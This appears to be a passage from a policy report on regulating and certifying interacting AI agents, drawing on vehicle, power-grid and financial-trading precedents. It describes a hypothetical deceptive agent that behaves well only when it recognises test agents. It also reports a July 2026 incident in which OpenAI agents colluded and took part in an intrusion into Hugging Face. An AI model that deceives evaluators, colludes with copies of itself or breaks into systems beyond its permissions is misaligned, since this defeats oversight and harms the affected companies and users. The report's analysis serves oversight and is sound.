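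### How vehicle standards deal with other vehicles

Regulators already certify some interacting machines separately. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and Li and colleagues see it as an early form of seed-based testing. In one scenario, a slower car cuts in. If the approved car is closing at 12 metres per second, it must avoid a collision whenever the other car is more than 1.35 seconds (about 16 metres) away and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

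The car that cuts in follows a script and keeps a constant speed. It doesn't react to the approved car, so the scenario provides little evidence about how two approved cars would behave when reacting to each other.

Regulation 157 addresses one group effect, string instability, in which each car slows down more than the car in front. If each car's slowdown were 10 percent larger than that of the car ahead, a slowdown of 5 km/h would grow to about 34 km/h after 20 cars. The regulation requires strategies against significant string instability, and a tester can measure the effect with just two cars, one following the other. A line of cars from any mix of manufacturers won't amplify a slowdown if none of the cars does so individually.

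The same idea would have stopped the booksellers' price spiral. If Amazon had admitted only programs that never set a price above a rival's, no pair could have driven prices up without limit. But Amazon would also have had to refuse bordeebook's program, which priced 27 percent above its rival's and was harmless with most rivals. When agents are certified separately, a rule strict enough to make every combination safe will often forbid many safe combinations too.

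The standard IEEE 2846 instead lists the minimum assumptions that designers of a self-driving car should make about what other road users may do. According to IEEE, the engineering association that publishes it, the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system. It also doesn't prescribe how the car should respond, so two cars designed with the same assumptions could still respond in conflicting ways.

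In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend less on strict pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the car is safe, and monitoring on the road. Car regulators are relying less on fixed tests even though they have decades of experience and well-understood physics, which suggests that a fixed set of seed agents may not be enough for language models.

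### Solar panels that switched off together

Electricity grids provide a better record of what happens when many separately certified devices operate together. A solar panel feeds the grid through an inverter, which converts its current. Under an older German standard, inverters disconnected when the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 hertz to 50.2, according to ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System security with respect to disconnection rules* (2012). Disconnecting is sensible for one inverter, since a high frequency means the grid has too much power.

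The setting became dangerous once a large share of Germany's power came from panels that used it. The German economy ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* compares the possible loss to the capacity of 9 to 13 large power plants, while Europe's reserve could replace only 3 gigawatts. In December 2011 the frequency reached 50.16 hertz, but this was shortly before midnight, when solar panels produce nothing. The government ordered changes to hundreds of thousands of installations, according to pv magazine (2014). Inverters now reduce their output in stages, which has been compulsory across Europe since 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire.

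During a 2016 wildfire in California, a power line fault caused inverters to miscalculate the grid's frequency, and 1.2 gigawatts of solar power switched off, according to Darbali-Zamora, Johnson and colleagues in *Evaluation of Photovoltaic Inverters Under Balanced and Unbalanced Voltage Phase Angle Jump*. The 2018 edition of IEEE 1547, the American standard for connecting these devices, therefore requires them to keep running through such disturbances. It also requires some checks of the installed facility as well as the certified equipment, according to EPRI's *Current Status of Equipment and Practices*.

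In both places, engineers made the grid safer by changing what they required of each inverter, so certifying devices separately can prevent a group failure. But the engineers had to understand how the group would fail before they could write the right requirement. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the engineering firm DNV, concludes that testing components without also testing the system isn't enough.

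The German case also shows a practical gap in the seed method. The definition of compatibility covers any number of copies, but a developer could run an agent with every seed in groups of six, as in the warehouse, and never see a failure that occurs only with 100,000 copies.

### What language-model agents would need

A regulator could rely on seed agents to certify agents that run on language models only if four conditions held. One holds for some kinds of harm. The other three (a faithful simulator, stable behaviour and honest conduct in tests) are missing today.

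Everybody has to agree on which outcomes are unacceptable. This is easy for a payment above the owner's limit or a leak of private data, but much harder for a price that may be too high. Vehicle regulators have also found it difficult. The new driving rules forbid unreasonable disruption to traffic, and the guidance had to be reworded to make clear that cars may still join a motorway or slow for traffic lights, although other drivers then have to adjust (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

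The simulator has to predict what any group of agents will do. A few equations are enough to simulate braking cars, but a simulated used-car market has to reproduce buyers, dealers, lenders and their agents. The new driving rules require manufacturers' virtual tests to meet strict credibility criteria. A proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's scope and limitations. Work on agents is at an earlier stage, and the Cooperative AI Foundation is still asking researchers to build realistic and reproducible test sites.

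Language models also respond differently to the same message on different occasions. Li and colleagues allow for this randomness by counting every outcome whose likelihood exceeds a chosen threshold. Testers would need thousands of runs for each group to estimate those likelihoods.

For certification to work, the agent a customer uses has to behave like the one that passed the test. Unlike a car's braking rate, which changes slowly, an agent's memory can change with every conversation, even if the developer never updates the agent. On Microsoft's live network, some agents became more cautious just from reading what others had posted. Users also change agents' instructions and tools, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that certifying the companies behind agents could be ineffective if many users modify and deploy their own.

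A regulator could cancel a certificate when an agent's behaviour drifts, but somebody has to define how much drift is too much. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for economies run by autonomous agents, lists this as an unsolved problem, along with what should happen to an agent's existing contracts when it loses its certificate. It also points out that certificates from different auditors can't be compared without a standard benchmark.

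Finally, the agent has to behave in tests as it does in use. Publishing the seed agents makes this harder, because a new agent may learn to recognise them. Suppose a deceptive agent behaves exactly like an honest one with the seeds and with copies of itself, but cheats everyone else. Every experiment in a seed-only test gives the same result for both agents. A sound test must then reject the honest agent too, by the limit Li and colleagues proved. If every honest agent could have such a deceptive counterpart, the test could approve no agents.

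A certifier could respond by keeping some reference agents secret. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes something similar for certificates that state how independently an agent acts. Under this proposal, the developer gives a working agent to an outside body, which runs private evaluations. Secrecy makes the test harder to recognise, but the developer has to trust the certifier with an unreleased product, which the seed method was meant to avoid.

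For now, a regulator would do better to certify a simple program that sits between the agent and the market. In the car loan case, such a program could block the buyer's agent after three quotes for the same car. The interest rate would then rise from 8 percent to at most 8.9 percent, instead of to 14 percent. A fixed program doesn't change over time or behave differently when tested, and an inspector can read all of it. But it can enforce only the limits somebody thought to write down. A cap on quotes, for example, wouldn't stop two sellers' agents from agreeing on a price in ordinary messages.

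## Whether a check at release comes too late

A certificate describes an agent as it was when tested, so regulators have to decide when to test. Supporters of a check at release argue that the developer has the most control then. It holds every copy, can change anything, and has no customers who depend on the agent. Once customers connect the agent to their own tools and to other companies' agents, even a small correction may break something.

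Some critics argue that developers use agents internally long before releasing them, so harm can start before a release check. Others argue that agents and whatever they interact with keep changing, so an agent that was tested accurately can still start causing harm much later.

### Harm before release

Developers often use a model for months before the public can. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). Anthropic's staff used successive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. Secure AI Now, a campaign group, argues in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that this internal use may carry the most significant near-term risks, because the agents have broad permissions and help build their successors.

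In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately in an internal test coordinated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A check at release would have come too late to prevent this.

On 28 July METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, set out how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. It wants companies to log every case in which an agent acts against its users' intentions, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an investigation should establish what the agents did, including whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs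 had rewarded the behaviour. The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of its agents' work, and the two groups published a 91-page analysis in August. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, but Forlini reports that the activity leading up to the intrusion began in May. A law could let the investigators choose the period, but they might still struggle to keep up. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) quotes one of them as writing that the difficulty of overseeing agents is growing faster than the help AI gives people in overseeing them.

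Laboratory heads Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk responded by backing Dario Amodei's call to slow development, as Soares reports, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss it. Slower development would leave more time for checks at every stage, but it wouldn't by itself make existing agents, such as those in the July incident, safer.

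Others asked for new rules:

- Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containment to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment means keeping a model inside the environment where its developer is testing it.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the same bill lets developers make the initial decision to release a dangerous model. In October it proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.
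- Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called for binding rules during development, before deployment and after widespread use, according to Lori Trahan's office, in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the incident in September. Besides providing for tests before internal use, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

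A test before internal use wouldn't necessarily have prevented the July incident either, because the agents were already being tested when it happened. Testers have to run a model to find out what it does, so the rules for the stage before internal use have to cover the test itself. They could require strong isolation, live monitoring, and a person with the authority to stop the run.

### What the laws count as deployment

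Whether the law covers a company's internal agents depends largely on a few definitions.

The EU's AI Act attaches most of its duties to two events. A provider places an AI system or model on the market when it first makes the system or model available in the EU as part of a business, even for free. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use in the EU, to a customer or for its own use.

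The words "own use" clearly cover some internal agents. A bank in Frankfurt that builds an agent to judge loan applications puts it into service, even if no other company ever receives it. But the definition of putting into service mentions only systems, not the general-purpose models they run on. A laboratory in California that tests a new model on its own computers may have neither placed it on the market nor put it into service.

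Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. The Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. One of its recitals, which help courts interpret the Act, says that under some conditions the duties on models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes. But it also says that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk.

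The Commission told Soares that the duties on an advanced model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading is easiest to apply to a model that eventually reaches the market, since the duties can then cover its earlier training, and harder to apply to one that never leaves the company. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

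Two American state laws avoid this problem by explicitly covering internal use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the safety framework that a developer publishes under these laws must address decisions about internal use as well as deployment.

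The FRONTIER Act's July text uses both approaches. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The public report that a developer owes when it deploys a model therefore never falls due for a model that stays inside the company. But several other duties in the U.S. Congress text mention internal use separately:

- A large developer's safety framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally.
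- A large developer must send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- A very large developer's independent verifier must assess internal use as well as release.
- The Commerce Secretary may suspend internal use that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Law | Does it cover agents used only inside a company? | Status |
|---|---|---|
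| EU AI Act | Yes for high-risk systems put into service in the EU; disputed for general-purpose models | Partly in force |
| SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risk at large developers | In force |
| RAISE Act | Yes, for catastrophic risk at large developers | Starts in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, except for the public report on each model | Bill |

SB 53 already applied to OpenAI in July, and it didn't prevent the intrusion. It requires a developer to have and follow a process for managing internal risks, but no outsider has to approve the process. The law also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines much as the FRONTIER Act does. A developer could comply with the law and still pay little attention to agents that might break into another company.

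The laws also differ in which incidents a developer must report and how quickly. Under the July text, a developer must report losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt. State laws generally require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The July text and New York give developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days.

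A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in July. The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Forlini reports that OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. The long delay came before the company knew its agents were involved. A duty to monitor agents during tests would probably have helped more than a duty to report quickly.

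### When a released agent becomes a different one

After release, the legal question is how much an agent can change before its old approval stops counting. Article 3(23) of the AI Act answers with the idea of a substantial modification. A change to a system already on the market or in service is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its original conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
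2. The change affects whether the system meets those requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

A high-risk system that undergoes such a change needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider set out in advance in its technical documents don't require one. The rule suits products that change rarely and in numbered versions better than it suits agents, as a hypothetical case set in 2028 illustrates.

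A water company uses a certified purchasing agent to buy the chlorine that keeps its drinking water safe. Suppose this use makes the agent high-risk. The company uses one tonne a day, and the agent places an order when ten tonnes are left. Its usual supplier delivers in three days. The agent's instructions are to get a low price and never let the chlorine run out.

The agent's provider then replaces the underlying model with a newer one that bargains harder. The company also adds a new supplier, whose own agent offers 2 percent off for every three-day delay the buyer accepts. The old model turns down all delays. The new model compares each delay with the original ten days of stock, so each looks safe, and it accepts three in a row.

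| | Usual supplier, no discount for waiting | New supplier, discount for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Delivery on day 3 | Agent declines the delays; delivery on day 3 |
| New model | Delivery on day 3 | Agent accepts three delays; delivery on day 12 |

The stock lasts ten days, so the company has no chlorine for two days. Neither change does any harm without the other.

Neither change is likely to require a new assessment. If the provider's original documents described a plan to move to newer versions of the model, the replacement is a planned change. If they didn't, the provider has to ask whether the new model affects compliance. The obvious way to find out is to repeat the certification tests, but those tests use the usual supplier, and the agent passes them all. The agent's purpose hasn't changed either, since it still buys chlorine.

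The rule is even harder to apply to the new supplier, because Article 3(23) concerns a change to the AI system and the supplier's agent isn't part of the water company's system. The Act's duty to monitor interactions might reveal the problem, but probably only after the agent had accepted a delay.

A stricter rule could treat every new model as a substantial modification, so the provider would have to get a new assessment. But the agent would pass again if the assessor tested it with the old supplier, so the assessor also needs to test it with a supplier that makes unfamiliar offers.

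Memory creates a different difficulty because it can change how an agent acts without anyone deciding to make the change. Suppose that after months of punctual deliveries, the agent starts ordering chlorine when five tonnes are left instead of ten. A single three-day delay would leave the company without chlorine for a day. If the provider wrote in its documents that the agent would learn delivery times, this would be a planned change too.

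Providers could solve part of this problem by specifying in advance how far learning may change an agent's behaviour. For example, the documents might allow the agent to order when it has between eight and twelve tonnes left, and classify ordering at any other level as unplanned. A simple program could enforce that range, but it couldn't prevent a gradual change in how readily an agent trusts strangers.

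The person responsible can change as well. Under the AI Act, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the water company installed the new model itself, it might take on all the provider's duties for an agent it didn't build.

### Approving again, and withdrawing approval

One remedy is to make approval expire. A fixed term is easy to administer, but it works poorly when changes are frequent. If an agent's model or partners change at random, once a month on average, the chance that nothing has changed after three months is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. A one-year certificate would then be out of date for most of its term.

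Another approach is to reassess an agent after particular events. For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act's July text lets the government order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. If new information, unexpected abilities or changes to a model undermine the verifier's earlier findings, the verifier must report this within seven days. The developer then has up to 21 days to send the government its response. The verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary sooner, within 72 hours.

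The bill doesn't cover water companies, but a similar timetable would be too slow for a company with ten days' supply of chlorine. A faster scheme could require different checks for different changes. Adding a supplier might require a one-hour automatic test, while a new model or a higher spending limit would require a full assessment. Developers would still need to run the short test with several kinds of partner, or it would miss the combination that failed here.

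An agent can be withdrawn when reassessment finds a danger too late to fix it quietly. Under the U.S. Congress text, the Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.

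A developer might respond to an order by retiring the model and carrying on with a similar one. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised this problem about the EU's powers in an interview with Soares. Under the July text, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs, unless the order states otherwise.

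Stopping an agent completely can cause harm too. If the water company's agent stopped without warning and nobody took over, the chlorine would run out anyway. If hundreds of companies switched to the same replacement on the same day, their agents would form a large new group that nobody had tested together. Pandit suggests a narrower measure: restricting a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problem. Similarly, a regulator could suspend the purchasing agent's power to accept delays but let it keep ordering.

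### Copies that nobody can recall

Reassessment and withdrawal both depend on somebody controlling the agent. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who is running it, what they have changed or which other agents it now interacts with. The developer can't monitor the copies or replace them with a safer version, and nobody can apply for a new approval that covers them all.

A withdrawal order would have little effect on copies people have already downloaded. Under the July text, an order would cover modified versions of a model but bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Somebody who downloaded the weights last year and works alone is probably not bound. Even under a broader order, if 10,000 people had the weights and 99 percent obeyed, 100 would still have a copy, and any of them could publish it again.

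California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down models and their copies. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Such companies could refuse to run a banned model, which would limit the number of copies of a very large one but wouldn't affect models small enough to run on a customer's own machines.

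A check at release is most valuable for open-weight models, because it is the last check that can prevent harm. It is also less reliable for them, because users can train away the behaviour that passed the test. Testers could partly allow for this by retraining the model as a hostile user might and testing the result.

The July text treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report but no delay. A waiting period of, for example, 60 days would give outsiders time to object while the developer could still decide not to publish.

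### Evidence that would favour each moment

When to check an agent depends on when failures begin, which nobody has measured properly. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, METR described 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their best internal models for the study. That is too many incidents to blame on a single careless laboratory. But the study covered only internal agents, so it can't establish whether agents misbehave more often before or after release.

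A useful incident register would record when the harm began and what had last changed in the agent or its partners. Investigators could then run the agent as it was released, with the partners available that day. If it failed in the same way, a good test at release could have caught the problem, but if it failed only after later changes, even a perfect test would have missed it. METR's proposed right to run the models and reproduce their behaviour would make such replays possible, as long as developers kept old versions.

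Suppose investigators studied 100 incidents in this way. If 20 began at the developer, 60 reappeared in the replay and 20 did not, regulators should put most of their effort into checks at release. If the replay reproduced only 15 and another 65 depended on later changes, they should put most of it into monitoring and reassessment. They would also have to weigh severity, because one irreversible accident inside a laboratory could matter more than dozens of overpriced deals.

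Until somebody collects this evidence, the July incident is reason enough to require containment and monitoring during internal tests, which no check at release can replace. For agents that run on their developers' own computers, a modest check at release followed by close attention seems the better choice, because the developer can still correct its mistakes. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after publication, so the strictest check should come before then.

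## What rules for trading and pricing algorithms have achieved

Financial regulators have spent more than fifteen years writing rules for trading programs that react to one another. These rules require checks before a program is used, limits while it runs and halts when something goes wrong. Most of the rules followed a US stock market crash on 6 May 2010.

### The Flash Crash

Two American regulators investigated the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their staff report.

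At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Bad news about European debt had already pushed share prices down, and buyers were becoming scarce. The fund set the program to target sales equal to 9 percent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

That rule is usually reasonable, because heavy trading tends to mean plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds and hold very little. When they resold the contracts to one another, the trading volume rose and the fund's program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, for example, the program sells 900. If the traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though nobody wants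 to own more contracts.

| Time | What happened in the futures market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated, and the price falls 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
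| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices stabilise and a recovery soon begins |

The futures price had fallen more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. A pause in trading gave buyers time to return, and it worked even though nobody knew what had caused the fall.

A second crisis then began in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that a person could check what was happening. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers, much as the safeguards in the German solar inverters protected each inverter but put the grid at risk. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator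 cancelled all of these trades that evening.

The fund's order can't explain the crash by itself, because the program sold more than twice as fast while prices were recovering as it did while they were falling. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes during the recovery. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

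Later work complicated the official account further. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Tests of their programs would therefore have looked normal both on an ordinary day and during the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with placing large sell orders on the day of the crash and cancelling them before anybody could accept. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

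### What firms and exchanges must now do

American regulators introduced four main protections:

- From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10 percent in five minutes.
- Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits before they reach an exchange. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.
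- Price bands replaced the 2010 pauses from April 2013. For most large companies' shares, trades can't take place more than 5 percent above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.
- Revised market-wide halts took effect at the same time. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, except late in the day. At 20 percent it stops until the next day.

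The bands would have prevented the one-penny trades, and the 7 percent halt would have stopped the whole market on 6 May 2010, when the index was down more than 8 percent at its lowest.

The EU has had more detailed rules since January 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers trading firms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers exchanges and other trading venues. A firm with a new trading algorithm must go through these steps:

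1. Test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading.
2. Pass a conformance test on the exchange's own facilities, which checks that the algorithm can place, change and cancel orders and cope with a lost connection.
3. Certify to the exchange that it has tested the algorithm against disorderly markets, and explain how.
4. Start with preset limits on the number and value of orders, the positions the algorithm may build up, and the number of products and exchanges on which it may trade.
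5. Keep a kill function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.
6. Review all its algorithms every year, and test them again before any substantial update.

The exchange must limit the price and size of each order, restrict how many orders a member sends per second, raise alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to halt trading automatically. It must also provide a simulator or dummy products for firms to test their algorithms in disorderly conditions.

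But the conformance test covers how an algorithm works with the exchange's software, not with other firms' algorithms. The exchange doesn't have to check whether a firm's own test for disorderly markets was adequate, and the firm doesn't have to use the exchange's simulator for that test. Neither regulation requires two firms to run their algorithms together. European finance's closest equivalent to a required pre-release test for interacting algorithms therefore mostly tests them individually, with limits and halts to handle problems the test misses.

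In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* for national supervisors. The briefing treats retraining a machine-learning component as a change after which firms should consider new tests. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The briefing deals with agents that change after release better than the AI Act does, although it isn't binding.

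ESMA also recommends that supervisors check how firms account for AI in their annual reviews. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, firms should pay particular attention to trading signals from generative AI or other unpredictable methods when setting their order limits. The AI Act doesn't currently classify AI trading as a high-risk use.

The rules are also clear about who is responsible. A trading firm that uses someone else's algorithm is fully responsible for complying with the trading rules, and a broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange must apply its own controls to their orders. In the car loan case, by contrast, each of three firms could blame the others.

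### Knight Capital and the missed server

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. Rule 15c3-5 had applied to the firm for more than a year by then. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how the failure happened.

To prepare for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight began copying new software to its eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, which had counted the shares bought or sold for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting elsewhere in the program without retesting the old function. The new software reused the signal that switched the old function on.

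When the service opened, seven of Knight's servers worked correctly, but the eighth sent orders nonstop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

Knight had released the software in stages, but the service that used it opened only after the last stage, so the stages provided no evidence of how the software would behave in use. A staged release provides that evidence only if it includes real use at each stage.

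The firm also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected it to any system that could stop trading. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, adding almost $2.5 million per second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight instead relied on staff to watch a screen that didn't show the limits. Its computers had also sent 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

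### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the wrong field. This created an order for $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
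| Blocks that the trader couldn't override stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system blocked before execution | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended during execution | $163 billion |
| Citigroup actually sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls blocked or suspended orders worth about $418 billion, or 94 percent of the total. The algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the day, so the trader had time to notice and cancel the remaining orders after 14 minutes.

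But the $1.4 billion was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash* (Mellor, 2022) reports a fall of 7.9 percent in Sweden's main index. The trader had seen a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and had overridden all that could be overridden. Citigroup's London desk had no limit on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013.

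The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, fined it another £33.9 million, partly for breaking the PRA's rule on algorithmic trading (PRA's *Final Notice* (2024)).

The two accidents show that a check inside a firm can catch errors that an exchange can't. Only Citigroup could have known that its trader meant $58 million, and only Knight could have known that it had already filled its customers' orders. An exchange would have seen only valid orders from a recognised member. But checks inside a firm work badly when the harm comes from several firms' programs. In 2010 the futures exchange, which could see all the trading in its market, ended the first crisis in five seconds, while the firms' own pauses made the second one worse.

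The exchanges helped less in the 2022 flash crash. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* (2022) reports that each share on the Nordic exchanges had its own thresholds, and that the exchange saw no reason to cancel any trades. Separate thresholds can miss a fall spread over hundreds of shares, just as separate limits on agents can miss what a group is doing. ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, said afterwards that the crash showed a need to review temporary halts (Jones, 2022, *Better derivatives data needed after LME nickel halt, says EU watchdog*).

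European supervisors jointly examined firms' controls in 2024. Most firms had built limits into their trading, but ESMA found that how firms set and governed these limits was "often divergent and not always robust". Requiring every firm to have a limit doesn't achieve much if the limit is too high. Citigroup had a limit of $2 billion for each share in a basket, 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader meant to sell.

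Accidents can show how controls fail but not how often they succeed, because an order that a control stops doesn't make the news. Still, flash crashes haven't disappeared. *Flash crashes on sovereign bond markets* (Bouveret, Haferkorn and colleagues, 2022) reports that they became more frequent in government bonds as automated trading developed.

### Whether halts calm a market

A trading halt gives people time to check the news, correct mistakes and find buyers. But the prospect of a halt can lead investors to sell early, because they fear being unable to sell later. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the threshold that triggers a halt.

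The clearest warning comes from China, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index of large companies fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. The index hit both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it fell 5 percent soon after opening and reached 7 percent within a few minutes of trading resuming, so the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. The two thresholds were so close together that investors who saw the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

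American thresholds are further apart and have done better. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, falls of 7 percent triggered halts on four days. On three of them the market closed below the level at which trading had stopped, so the halts didn't reverse the falls. But the index never fell by 13 percent, the next threshold, so the halts may have helped, although nobody can know what would have happened without them.

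*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), an ESMA study, examined trading halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 financial products on European venues and found that prices were less volatile after the halts. Such results need some caution, because exchanges halt trading at the most extreme moments, and prices often become calmer after those anyway.

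Halts can also move a problem elsewhere. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Some of the funds consisted of shares that had stopped trading, so dealers couldn't work out what the funds were worth and offered very low prices. A halt on one platform for AI agents could likewise leave agents elsewhere without prices they depend on.

The evidence supports using halts for sudden falls with no real cause, like the one in 2010. It's weaker for falls that reflect bad news, which a halt may only delay. The details of how halts work also matter, and regulators are still changing them. ESMA proposed new European rules on circuit breakers in April 2025, according to the financial news service Mondo Visione, but the 2017 regulation was still in force in September 2026.

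### Petrol prices that rose slowly

All these protections look for something abrupt, such as an enormous order or a sudden fall. Pricing algorithms can do harm without either.

The best evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, the source of the 28 percent figure in the Cooperative AI Foundation's survey. They used a public database to which stations must report every price change. The database doesn't record which stations use pricing software, so the economists inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. For example, they counted a station as an adopter if it began to change its prices more often and, at about the same time, to respond to rivals faster.

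Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. A well-run station, for instance, might both buy software and earn higher margins. To allow for this, the economists used the behaviour of each station's brand, because stations are more likely to adopt the software when their brand's head office promotes it, for reasons largely unrelated to local conditions.

The results depended on who else had adopted:

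| Market | Change in margins |
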